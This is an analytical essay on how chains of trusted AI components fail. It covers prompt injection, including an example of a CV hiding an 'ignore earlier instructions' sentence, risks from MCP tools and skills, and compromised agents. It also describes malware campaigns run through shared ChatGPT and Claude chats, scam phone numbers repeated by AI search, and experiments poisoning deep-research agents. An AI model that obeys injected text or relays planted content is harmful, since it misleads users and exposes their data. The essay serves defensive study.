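# How chains of individually trusted AI components fail, and whether trust can be combined safely

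## What it means to trust a chain of AI components

An AI assistant rarely produces a result alone. When someone asks an assistant how to install a program, a search engine selects web pages, hosting platforms deliver them, a language model condenses them into steps, and the person follows the steps, perhaps from habit and without reading closely. Each of these is a component, which is any part the result depends on, including people. A chain is a sequence of components in which each acts on what the previous one delivered. Most components in such a chain deserve some trust, but it is much less clear that the chain as a whole does.

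Trusting a component here means relying on it for a particular property. A user can rely on a hosting platform to deliver a file intact without relying on it to have inspected the file. An assurance is what a check, brand, signature or domain establishes about a component or its content. In its 2022 guide to engineering secure systems, NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction between the trust that others place in an element and the element's trustworthiness. In that account, the entities that depend on an element determine how trustworthy it has to be, so the same component can be good enough for one use and inadequate for another.

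Google Forms, for example, lets anyone build a questionnaire that Google then serves from its own domain. A form that a fraudster wrote to collect payroll passwords can therefore have a genuine Google address, because the address shows only who hosts the page. According to WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, fraudsters favor the service partly because people trust it and partly because traditional email filters often let its links through. GRCC's *Reporting a Google Form as Spam/Phishing*, a college help page, notes that Google prints a line at the bottom of its forms telling people never to submit passwords there. This warning may help people who read that far, but it has no effect on a filter that checks only the domain.

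The other remedy is to change what visitors can infer from the domain. In 2013, the code-hosting company GitHub moved its users' websites from github.com to a separate domain, github.io (GitHub, 2013). One reason was that a fraudster could put up a page with an official-sounding name under github.com and ask visitors for passwords, relying on the domain for a "false sense of trust". GitHub had no evidence that anyone had lost an account this way. It said that after the move, people could assume that any website under github.com was an official product. The change covered only websites. Strangers can still upload code and text that github.com displays, so the domain identifies who runs the site but not who wrote a given file.

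### Agents, tools, skills and retrieved text

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment from the text so far. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read, write, run commands or contact services. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists tools, outside data sources, memory and planning routines as the components that usually surround the model. The user gives the agent delegated authority, which is permission to act on the user's behalf, for example in a mailbox or a payment system.

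A tool is a program that the model can call by writing a structured request. Ordinary software runs the program and places its output in the model's input. Developers once had to build each of these connections separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common standard for them. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares it to a USB-C port. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, illustrates it with a travel assistant. The user types a few words into an app, which passes them to the model. The model turns them into requests, a client library translates these into the protocol's messages, and an MCP server matches each message to a tool that can look up flights or visa rules. The results return by the same path. Even this simple task depends on half a dozen components,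 several of which the traveler has never heard of. Such arrangements are now common. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's developer kits and over 950 servers in the company's own directory.

Skills are another way to extend an agent. The format's official site, Agent Skills, defines a skill as a folder containing a file of instructions for a specific task and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference material. The agent loads the folder when it needs it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* announced the format as an open standard in December 2025, so a skill written for one company's agent can work in another's. Installing a skill can therefore mean trusting both instructions and code written by a stranger.

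Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in a model's input so that its answer draws on them. An assistant with web search retrieves web pages, and an office assistant retrieves emails and files. The model receives this material in the same stream of text as the user's request, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter has a model score job applications, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may follow that sentence even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

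The title compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's data to the database engine separately, so that the engine never interprets the data as a query. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking untrusted passages or training the model to give them less weight, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever remove the problem entirely.

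### The confused deputy

The underlying difficulty is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, in a system directory. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the system directory, where the statistics file was kept.

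The same directory held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a license to write in that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The user had no authority to write to the billing file, but got the compiler to use its own authority to do so. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to misuse it by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traces the confusion to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the system's authority for writing statistics and the user's for writing debugging output, and it had no way to indicate which one a given write relied on.

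The obvious fixes had problems. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to add each new one to the list. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy concluded that the system should use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file along with the job, so a user without a capability for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler's output there.

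David C accepts the diagnosis, and calls language models "inherently confusable", but doubts that the solution transfers in full to agents. Hardy's compiler wrote statistics at one place in its code and debugging output at another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model's output depends on its whole input at once, and no line of code marks where the recruiter's wishes stop and the candidate's begin. Limits then have to come from the software around the model. One rule that David C finds attractive, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. This is close to Hardy's principle, but it is restrictive, since an assistant reading a stranger's email could not, while doing so, use any power that its owner would deny the stranger.

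### Three ways a chain fails

An assurance gap is the difference between what a link establishes and what the next link takes it to establish. The email filter that passes a fraudulent form because Google hosts it is one example. Another is the victims of malware instructions in shared AI chats, who took an AI company's domain as a sign that the company stood behind the text. MCP has similar gaps. A server can label its tools, for instance as read-only, but the protocol's maintainers stress on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that these labels are hints, because a tool labeled read-only can still delete the user's files. Client software should weigh the label by what it knows of the server. The maintainers add that in practice most clients treat installation as the signal of trust, but installation establishes only that someone once chose to install the server.

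A component can also change after it has been checked. The NSA warns that a server a user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without new approval. The approval was accurate when the user gave it, but the system keeps relying on it after the server has changed.

A compromised link is a trusted component that passes harm or credentials onward after an attacker takes it over. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that handles a firm's purchasing. To avoid friction, the firm gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. Other agents begin to rely on its outputs. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to gain the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because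 the logs show a trusted agent doing permitted things.

In a harmful combination, every component behaves as described and is harmless alone, but together they cause harm. The Model Context Protocol maintainers observe that the safety of an email search tool depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. If the agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send messages out, a stranger may be able to put instructions on a page that make the agent send them the user's private email. The user assembled this combination, often from several suppliers, none of whom could have seen all of it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, treats it as characteristic of agents that authorized actions can combine to cause harm when no single action is harmful.

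These labels describe aspects of an incident, and one incident can have several. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent uses an outside scheduling component that received wide access when the system started. An attacker takes over the component, which makes it a compromised link. The agent keeps relying on the permission check from start-up as if it covered each later request, which is an assurance gap. Hardy's story also has two aspects. The operating system treated a license to write in a directory as approval of this particular write, yet each part did what its designers intended. The labels are worth keeping apart because the problems need different repairs. For example, revoking stolen credentials deals with a compromised link but does not fix a harmful combination.

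### Why multiplying failure rates misleads

Suppose a chain has five links, each of which fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, and suppose any single failure spoils the result. The chain works only when all five links work, so its failure rate is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 1 − 0.951 ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9%.

This is a sensible estimate for accidents. It depends little on whether the failures are independent, because if five components each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is never more than 5%.

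The 1% failure rate is an average over ordinary inputs, so it does not apply to inputs chosen by an attacker. If one web page in a hundred misleads a model, an attacker can study what those pages have in common and publish a similar one. For people who reach that page, the failure rate may be close to 100%. The attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and real attackers improve with practice. David C expects attackers to need to refine their attacks, and therefore advises defenders to watch for failed tool calls, which may be early attempts.

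Independence matters far more when the links are there to catch one another's mistakes. Suppose harm gets through only if five checks all miss it. If each check independently misses 1% of harmful cases, all five miss one in ten billion. But if all five accept a page because it sits on a well-known domain, they miss the same pages, and the rate rises to 1%, a hundred million times higher. An attacker looks for a case that every check misses, and needs to find only one. NIST recommends variety in a system's design partly to avoid such shared failures.

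The calculation also omits failures caused by combining components that each work correctly. If every link's failure rate were zero, the formula would predict a chain that never fails, but Tymshare's billing file would still be lost. NIST warns against inferring the trustworthiness of a whole from claims about its parts. Later formal proofs establish this point precisely for particular properties. NIST also rejects the fallback assumption that a system is as trustworthy as its least trustworthy element, and says engineers have to assess the assembled system itself.

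There is still little evidence on how far real AI systems depart from independence. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, uses the term "trust inheritance" for cases where a later stage accepts an earlier stage's output without checking it, and argues that this recurs throughout systems built on language models. An early error can then carry through every later stage. Schwarz catalogued 41 patterns of risk and tested most of them on three commercial models and one small local model in August and September 2025, with 50 or 100 trials per model in each experiment. Given disguised or indirect text, the models often did more than interpret it and produced code or step-by-step plans that nobody had explicitly requested.

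But the tests used only text, and no model had tools. Where a pattern involved an earlier component, such as software that reads text from images, Schwarz typed in what that component would plausibly have passed on. The results are decent evidence that models, at least those of 2025, will act on inherited text as if someone had authorized it. They don't show how often a deployed chain, with its own filters and permission checks, would have gone on to do harm. The NSA lists the same problem, one agent assuming that another's output is valid, among the risks of MCP systems, but it doesn't give a rate either.

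## Malware instructions in shared AI chats advertised through search

On December 5, 2025, analysts at the security company Huntress examined an alert about Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reports that a Mac user had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS" and found links to two AI conversations near the top of the results, one on chatgpt.com and one on grok.com. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation, read through its steps, and pasted a command from it into Terminal, the Mac program for typing instructions directly to the operating system. The analysts had expected to trace the alert to a phishing email or a doctored installer.

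The page was a real ChatGPT conversation on OpenAI's site. ChatGPT lets users publish conversations at public addresses, and the attackers had published this one. According to Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025), they steered ChatGPT into writing a step-by-step guide that installed malware when followed. They could then trim the conversation so that visitors saw only the part that looked helpful. The guide included an assurance that it would not touch readers' personal data.

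Part of the command was encoded, which hid the address it contacted. The command downloaded a script that prompted the user for the Mac's password, silently checked that it was correct, and used it to take full control of the Mac. The script then installed AMOS, which collected saved browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and sensitive documents and sent them to the attacker. If anything stopped AMOS, another script restarted it within a second. If the Mac had the Ledger or Trezor wallet apps, the malware replaced them with copies that prompted the owner for their recovery phrase.

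ClickFix tricks people into pasting and running a harmful command themselves. Usually a web page shows a fake error, or a fake check that the visitor is human, and presents the command as the way to get past it. Microsoft (2026) contrasts this with the traditional approach on Macs, in which the victim downloads an application. In the December case, the user also ran the attacker's command by hand, but without the usual lure. Because of that difference, Huntress at first wrote that the case was not ClickFix, but it later called the instructions "ClickFix-like".

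### What each layer of trust established

Huntress lists five layers of trust that the attack relied on: search, platform, format, content and behavior. At each layer, the user inferred much more than the layer established.

| Layer | What it established | What the user inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The link matched the query and had a place near the top of the page | Google had vetted the page or judged it the most useful |
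| Platform | OpenAI's servers delivered the page | OpenAI stood behind the advice |
| Format | The text came from a conversation with ChatGPT | ChatGPT would give the same answer to anyone who asked |
| Content | Terminal commands can free up disk space | This command would do so |
| Behavior | Pasting commands from help pages had worked before | It was safe this time |

The format layer is the one most specific to AI. A shared ChatGPT conversation about freeing up space looks much like one the reader started, but a stranger wrote the questions, decided when the answer was good enough, and chose what to publish. Readers of a public forum can reply that a command is dangerous, whereas a shared chat shows only the attacker's messages and the answers of a model that complied with them.

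None of the five layers inspected the command, so they did not work as five independent checks. They also reinforced one another, because a reader who already trusts the search engine and the domain has less reason to examine an encoded string.

### Ads or ordinary search results

Accounts of the December case differ on how the links reached the top of the page. Huntress's original report places them "above organic results", which suggests ads. But it also cites search engine optimization, techniques that raise a page's ranking without paying the search engine, and at one point describes the conversations as surfacing "organically". Malwarebytes's headline mentions ads, but its text gives both methods as possibilities.

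The ChatGPT link was an ad, at least when The Eclectic Light Company repeated the search. Its article *How online search and AI can install malware* provides the best evidence, reporting that the link was at the top of Google's sponsored results and that Google stopped showing the malicious sponsored links while the article was in preparation. In August 2026, Huntress came close to the same view in *The AI Attack Surface*, which still credits optimization but likens a later campaign to Huntress' own case because both involved sponsored results. Optimization may still have helped with some of the other queries for which Huntress found the poisoned results, such as "free up storage on Mac".

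Because the chats were advertised, their position at the top of the search results was weaker evidence that they were useful. Somebody paid for that position, whereas an unpaid ranking at least reflects an estimate of how useful a page is. Google has the advertiser's account and can examine it.

### Why Gatekeeper did not intervene

Gatekeeper is the part of macOS that checks downloaded applications before they first run. It works with quarantine, a marker that macOS attaches to newly downloaded files. A victim who downloads a suspicious application normally has to click past Gatekeeper's warnings to open it.

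Gatekeeper had nothing to check in the December attack because, according to Huntress, it does not inspect shell scripts or single commands typed into Terminal. The pasted command fetched its files with curl, a standard download tool that does not attach the quarantine marker. The attacker's script tried to remove the marker anyway, which Huntress found odd. Each part of macOS worked as Apple designed it, including Terminal, which ran the pasted text as a command from the owner.

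The user was in effect a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and used full authority over the Mac on behalf of an attacker who had none. The user had one late chance to stop, because the fake password prompt looked different from a real one. The Eclectic Light Company points out that a genuine Terminal prompt reads "Password:", shows a key symbol and hides what the user types, whereas the fake one read "System Password:" and displayed every character. Few people who need a guide to clearing disk space would know the difference.

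### From GitLab Pages to claude.ai

The same method soon appeared on a larger scale. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* covers one operation from April 8 to June 14, 2026. The attackers bought Google ads aimed mostly at people searching for AI developer tools. Anthropic's Claude was the main lure, but they also tried ChatGPT Codex, Perplexity, Cursor, JetBrains and, to a lesser extent, Mac cleanup guides. Trend Micro divides the operation into six waves. The daily averages below are calculated from its counts and dates.

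| Wave (2026) | Visits | Visits per day | Main host |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8–13 | 753 | 126 | GitLab Pages |
| April 14–21 | 246 | 31 | GitLab Pages |
| April 22–28 | 652 | 93 | GitLab Pages |
| April 29–May 5 | 248 | 35 | GitLab Pages |
| May 6–14 | 294 | 33 | claude.ai |
| May 21–June 14 | 337 | 13 | claude.ai |

The waves add up to 2,530 visits. In its summary, Trend Micro refers to more than 2,000 victims, and to "confirmed victims" by region, but its figures count visits. Taiwan's 30.5% share of the victims, for example, is its 772 visits divided by 2,530. Someone could visit the page without pasting the command, and the report doesn't give the number of infections.

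In the first four waves, the ads led to GitLab Pages, a free service that lets anyone put up a website under gitlab.io. The attackers gave their sites names similar to those of official download pages and replaced the sites quickly. On May 6 they began sending people to shared chats on claude.ai instead. They presented these chats as guides from Apple Support or a "Corda Team", with instructions to open Terminal and paste a command. The command installed MacSync, which steals browser logins, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys that developers use to reach servers. The malware first checked for a Russian keyboard layout and stopped if it found one.

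Trend Micro regards the move to claude.ai as a serious escalation because a browser or filter can no longer look for a misspelled address or a disreputable host. It is right about filters, but traffic fell after the move, from an average of about 68 visits a day in the first four waves to about 19 in the last two. The attackers may have bought fewer ads, Google may have removed them sooner, or Trend Micro may have seen a smaller share of the traffic. The move would still have helped the attackers if visitors to claude.ai were much more likely to run the command, but the visit counts don't show how many visitors ran it.

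After Trend Micro notified it, Anthropic banned the accounts responsible and disabled the malicious chats. Trend Micro says Anthropic was also adding protections to the sharing feature but does not describe them. Removing chats one at a time is slow, and an attacker can easily make new ones. Trend Micro found at least 61 shared chats and 33 new Google ad campaigns in the last wave alone.

Huntress investigated a case in which this kind of lure worked. Someone searched Google for Claude on a Mac, clicked a sponsored result and followed an "Apple Support" guide in a shared Claude chat. The MacSync malware then stole passwords, browser cookies, Telegram sessions and keys to cloud services. Huntress does not say whether this was the operation that Trend Micro tracked, though the lure and the malware match.

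### A download page, then a fake model

Later attackers relied less on the look of a conversation. Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026) describes a campaign that researchers at Push Security found in the spring or early summer. The attackers used ChatGPT's ability to display the results of code to build a complete web page inside a shared chat. The page looked like a notice from OpenAI saying that the website was too busy and users should install the desktop app. Google ads brought people to the notice, and its download button led to another site with a copy of the official download page.

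In July, another group did something similar with Claude, in a campaign Huntress named FakeAgent. Claude can produce small web pages and programs, called artifacts, which any user can publish on claude.ai. According to Securonix's summary of Huntress's investigation, people who searched Bing for the Claude desktop app saw several malicious ads, one of which linked to an artifact on the real claude.ai that imitated Anthropic's download page. The download button sent visitors to the attackers' own site, which delivered SectopRAT, a program that steals passwords and card details and gives the attackers remote control.

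FakeAgent was not ClickFix, because victims did not have to paste a command. It had another assurance gap further down the chain. The file victims downloaded, ClaudeDesktop.exe, was a renamed but genuine program from the software company JetBrains, with a valid signature. The attackers placed a doctored library next to it, and the program loaded the library as its own. The signature verified who made the program, but it did not cover the library.

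IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026) reports that the campaign affected at least 29 organizations on July 21 and 22. The artifact had about 7,100 views before Anthropic removed it. The removal blocked only one route of infection, and Huntress continued to see incidents from the same download site through August.

The campaign that Huntress reported in September used a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with particular instructions and can share. The attackers called theirs "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an OpenAI model. Some victims reached it through a sponsored Google result for "chatgpt". Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, writes that whatever people typed, the custom GPT gave essentially the same reply, telling them that ChatGPT was having problems and that they should use a backup site. The backup was a page on Google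 Sites, Google's free website builder, made to look like a security check from the internet company Cloudflare, with instructions to paste a command into Windows. Palmer (2026), in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*, adds that the command led to a signed Canon application, which the attackers used to load their own code, as the FakeAgent group had done with the JetBrains program. The result was another remote-control program that could record from the camera and microphone.

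Reports disagree on how many people this reached. Palmer gives at least 40 infections. Keverenge and 三村 (2026), in *ChatGPTのCustom GPTを悪用したClickFix型サイバー攻撃*, report at least 40 incidents connected to the Google Sites domain, of which Huntress could confirm only two that began with the custom GPT. The other victims may have arrived by different routes, so the confirmed minimum for the custom GPT itself is two.

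OpenAI had removed Plus 5.6 by September 25, and two days later Huntress found another custom GPT from the same campaign. Custom GPTs are a separate feature from shared chats, and this route should soon close for what appears to be an unrelated reason. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* confirms plans to retire custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans and recommends replacing them with plugins, which combine instructions with connected apps. Blanco (2026), in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, gives the date as December 11, 2026, after which links to the old GPTs will stop working.

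### How readily people follow the instructions

All of the pasted-command attacks depend on people following the page's instructions. Huntress asserts that users routinely paste commands from Stack Overflow, Reddit, Apple's support forums and AI conversations. In a statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign*, Push Security argues that AI tools have made installing software by command normal for people who lack the experience to recognize a harmful command. This is plausible and would explain why the attackers chose AI tools as lures, but it is the opinion of a company that investigates such attacks, offered without measurements.

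Measuring how often people follow the instructions requires both the number who saw them and the number who followed them. Trend Micro has only the first. For FakeAgent both kinds of figure exist, and dividing 29 organizations by 7,100 views gives 0.4%. This is not an infection rate, because Huntress sees only its own customers, one organization can have several infected machines, and some of the views may have been repeat visits or researchers. The true rate could be many times higher. These campaigns therefore provide no data comparable to Schwarz's trial counts for models acting on inherited text.

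Experience may not protect people much either. Trend Micro thinks the attackers chose developer tools because technically skilled users are more likely to accept command-line instructions without suspicion. Developers routinely paste installation commands, so the harmful guide's instructions look normal to them.

### How common these attacks are

Researchers tend to write up what is new, so reports of individual campaigns don't show how much of the overall problem each one represents. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* is a better guide because it reviews the security company's own cases from July 2, 2025 to June 29, 2026. Sophos had tagged 86 cases as involving AI and confirmed 34 of them as attacks. Its analysts added four from other investigations, for a total of 38.

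Attackers impersonated AI software in 30 of the 38 cases. Claude was the most common lure, appearing in 26. Typically the victim searched for an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious ad or a manipulated search result, and arrived at a lookalike site with a misspelled address. Sophos mentions only one case involving a shared ChatGPT link like those in the public reports. On this evidence, fake AI software is a common lure, but few of these attacks use malicious pages on an AI company's real domain.

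The review covers only one company's customers and only the cases that someone tagged as involving AI, and it ended before FakeAgent and Plus 5.6. Sophos also noticed a shift across three ClickFix campaigns against Mac users, from fake download sites to shared conversations on the real ChatGPT site, so the share could well be higher by now. But Huntress could tie only two of some 40 Plus 5.6 incidents to the page on chatgpt.com, which is consistent with the review, and lookalike sites seem to work well enough for most attackers.

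### What might stop them

Attackers usually reached victims through ads, so checking advertisers is a natural first defense. Google already lets people see an advertiser's verified name and location by opening a menu beside the ad, and Malwarebytes recommends doing so. This would probably have shown that the advertiser was not OpenAI or Anthropic, but few people look, and the ad itself shows the real domain. Trend Micro wants Google to apply stricter verification to any ad that leads to a gitlab.io site or a shared AI conversation. This seems reasonable, because honest advertisers rarely have reason to promote a stranger's chat.

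The AI companies could use the same clue, because when someone clicks a Google ad, the address they arrive at includes the ad campaign's number, so the company hosting the chat can tell that the visit was paid for. Trend Micro suggests that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain terminal commands or download instructions and also receive visitors from ads. Honest chats may have either feature but should rarely have both. This looks like the most promising of the proposed remedies. It would have applied to the December chats, the last two waves Trend Micro reported and, with some adjustment, FakeAgent. It would have worked less well on Plus 5.6, which offered only a link.

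Anthropic has adopted labels, at least for artifacts. Every artifact page carries the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified", as the FakeAgent page did. Despite this accurate warning, people in at least 29 organizations installed the malware. Some of the 7,100 viewers may have read the label and left. But like the line about passwords at the bottom of a Google Form, it has to counteract a page that an attacker designed to be convincing.

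If AI companies served user content from a separate domain, the address would show that a page came from a user. GitHub made this change in 2013, and GitLab puts its users' sites under gitlab.io, while its own site is gitlab.com. In the cases above, OpenAI and Anthropic served strangers' pages from the same domains as their products. If Anthropic had hosted artifacts on a different domain, the FakeAgent ad could not have displayed claude.ai. But attackers can still draw visitors to a separate domain. In the campaign Trend Micro described, 1,899 of the 2,530 visits came in the four waves that relied on GitLab Pages. Many people don't know the difference between gitlab.io and gitlab.com, and Trend Micro says that security filters tend to trust gitlab.io as well. Employers would benefit most clearly from a separate domain, because they could block user pages without blocking the product. With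 a shared domain, their filters have to examine the rest of the address, and Securonix warns that filters that approve a whole domain will miss these attacks.

The terminal program can also warn users when they paste a command. Such a warning covers commands from any page, whoever hosts it, so it is relevant to AMOS, MacSync and Plus 5.6, though not to FakeAgent's download. Huntress advises companies to also restrict scripts that run from the clipboard and allow only approved applications. But legitimate work looks much the same as an attack. Of the 86 cases that Sophos had tagged, 25 turned out to be harmless AI developer tools that had set off its behavioral detection. If warnings appear that often for harmless commands, people will learn to dismiss them, which is also a problem with approval prompts in agents. An attacker who writes the instructions can also tell the reader to expect the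 warning and click through it.

Simple rules for users have a similar weakness. Huntress's rule after Plus 5.6 was that no legitimate website asks visitors to paste a command to prove they are human. This is a good rule against fake security checks because it has no exceptions. No equally simple rule exists for installation guides, since many real tools are installed by command. Trend Micro recommends official package managers, which fetch software by name from a known collection. The user still types a command, but it names a package rather than an address supplied by a stranger.

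## False phone numbers on reputable websites repeated by AI search

Victims of the shared-chat campaigns saw the page the attacker had made, but an AI search tool reads pages for the user and may pass on only a sentence or a phone number. In 2025 Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number because he needed a shuttle to a cruise ship. According to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), he called a number highlighted in AI Overviews, Google's AI-written answers to some searches. The person who answered knew the prices and stops of the shuttles in Venice. Rivlin agreed to pay $768, and two fraudulent charges appeared on his card the next day. The reporter and Mike Blumenthal, an analyst of consumer search, then found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for Disney's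 and Princess's cruise lines.

Fake helplines are older than AI search. Ovide (2024) reported that about 22 minutes' work was enough to get a bogus number highlighted in Google search. Scammers usually post their number on review sites and message boards as a company's helpline, and if enough pages repeat it, Google may show it to people looking for the company.

In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described a larger operation against airlines. When its researchers asked an AI assistant, which Gizmodo identifies as Perplexity, for the official Emirates reservations number, the assistant gave a scam call center's number and labeled it official. It gave the same number when asked about booking with British Airways. AI Overviews gave several fraudulent Emirates numbers, with booking instructions. Aurascape believes this was the first real campaign of its kind, but the Post had reported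 Rivlin's case months earlier.

Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that three Israeli researchers built a system that has detected attacks on 374 brands, including airlines, travel platforms and banks. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reports that in October, Google's AI Overviews and its chatbot-style search, AI Mode, were still presenting scam call centers as official.

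In one of Couch-Friedman's cases, Marcia Hannon was rearranging Swiss International Air Lines flights for six elderly travelers. The number on their tickets was disconnected, and her place in the airline's chat queue had not changed in over an hour. She called the number that Google displayed, which may have come from an AI answer or an ordinary search result. The man who answered sent her an authorization form with the airline's logo, and she signed it. An unrelated merchant then tried to charge her card $4,500.

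In several of these cases, the genuine number was hard to find or didn't exist. Rivlin could not find Royal Caribbean's number in its app. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service, who reached someone asking them to share their screen and accept a request for money. Swiggy Instamart has no phone line, only chat. When a company publishes no number, planted pages may be the only ones that appear to provide one.

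### From a planted file to a phone call

The scammer first needs a page on somebody else's site. Couch-Friedman describes attackers who hack the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and publish PDF files there that the administrators don't notice. ZeroFox, another security company, found a PDF with false support details on a University of Michigan shared drive, and the PDF appeared among the top search results. A hacked site is a compromised link in the chain, but scammers also write Yelp reviews and YouTube descriptions, which requires no break-in because those sites let anyone post. Either way, the text appears at a well-known web address that, like a Google Form's, doesn't show who wrote it.

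Scammers do not always need a well-known host. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) relays a WIRED report that scammers plant numbers on low-profile sites. The security company CYJAX found 154 fake airline support pages on a free hosting service. Scammers probably use whatever sites are available, and the hacked government and university pages are more valuable to them.

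Next, the page has to rank well enough for the AI tool to retrieve it. According to Gizmodo's summary of Aurascape's report, the scammers copy the wording of likely questions, repeat the brand and number several times, and choose domains with high standing. A university's standing is a good reason to favor its pages for questions about the university, but search engines also count it for questions about an airline, where it is irrelevant.

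The tool then selects a passage. Scammers write in short questions and answers, which a model can extract whole. They also put emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers. According to Globes, this gets the numbers past filters, but the AI can still read them. A person who opened the file might wonder why a university was publishing an airline's booking line, but the model may receive only a few lines of the file.

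Rewriting removes another warning sign. The pages CYJAX found were unformatted text stuffed with phrases such as "Customer Service", which would put many readers off, but a model turns the same material into a clean sentence. Rewriting can also change who appears to be making the claim. When ProPublica searched for an award that a company with an apparently fictional website claimed to have won, Google's AI Overview listed the company among the award's "notable recipients", so the company's claim about itself appeared to come from Google.

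This fraud does not require prompt injection. The planted page contains false information, and the model treats it as fact. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data, which David C doubts is possible, would not prevent the fraud.

If the answer includes a citation, the user can recover some of the information that earlier stages removed, but only by opening the page. Once the user calls the number, there is no web address to inspect and no browser to issue a warning. The scammer can also answer doubts as they come up, as Rivlin's did when he questioned the fees. In the campaign Globes describes, the call centers offer to do the task the caller wanted and charge far more than the official price, so some victims may never realize they were scammed.

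In Hannon's case, the last check in the chain worked. American Express had flagged the charge as suspicious and did not approve it, even though she had signed for it. Its decision didn't depend on the search result or the logo, so the planted page could not mislead the company.

### Experiments with planted text

Early research on this problem concerned fixed collections of documents. The best-known attack, PoisonedRAG, showed that adding a few malicious texts to a collection could make a system return the attacker's chosen answer to a particular question. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) points out that such attacks generally assume the attacker can already write to the collection. They also target systems that retrieve once per question. On the open web, an attacker has to find somewhere to post the text and then hope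 that the search returns it.

Zhang and colleagues studied deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and compile a report with citations. To test whether running many searches makes any one page less important, they gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and recorded which pages the systems retrieved. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses were on sites where the public can post, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube. The same few pages kept recurring. The paper defines a page's recurrence as the share of a topic's questions for which the agent retrieves it. One YouTube video had a recurrence of 1 in OmniThink, which retrieved it for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons.

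An attacker can therefore add text to a page that agents already use, without knowing exactly what anyone will ask. The researchers simulated this by altering search results before they reached the agent, which left the real web unchanged. In one test, they added a sentence promoting an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the search snippet for a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread as its source.

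The chance of such a mention has two parts:

Pr(mention) = Pr(planted text returned) × Pr(mention, given that it was returned)

When a comment of as few as 13 words was planted on one page, the search returned it in 57–76% of runs. The paper defines its next figure, 38–51%, inconsistently. In the abstract, it is the share of reports that cited the comment, but in the introduction, it is the share that mentioned the promoted name, counting only runs that returned the comment. If the introduction is correct, multiplying the two ranges puts the overall mention rate somewhere between 22% and 39%. Even when the agent received complete Reddit threads, in which the comment made up at most 4% of the content, it mentioned the name in 30–53% of the runs that returned the comment.

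The rate was lower in a test closer to real use. After early publicity about the research, the moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements recognized that they were under attack and changed their practices. Zhang and colleagues then adapted 460 high-risk questions from related communities. Planting text on one page got a fake compound recommended 10% of the time.

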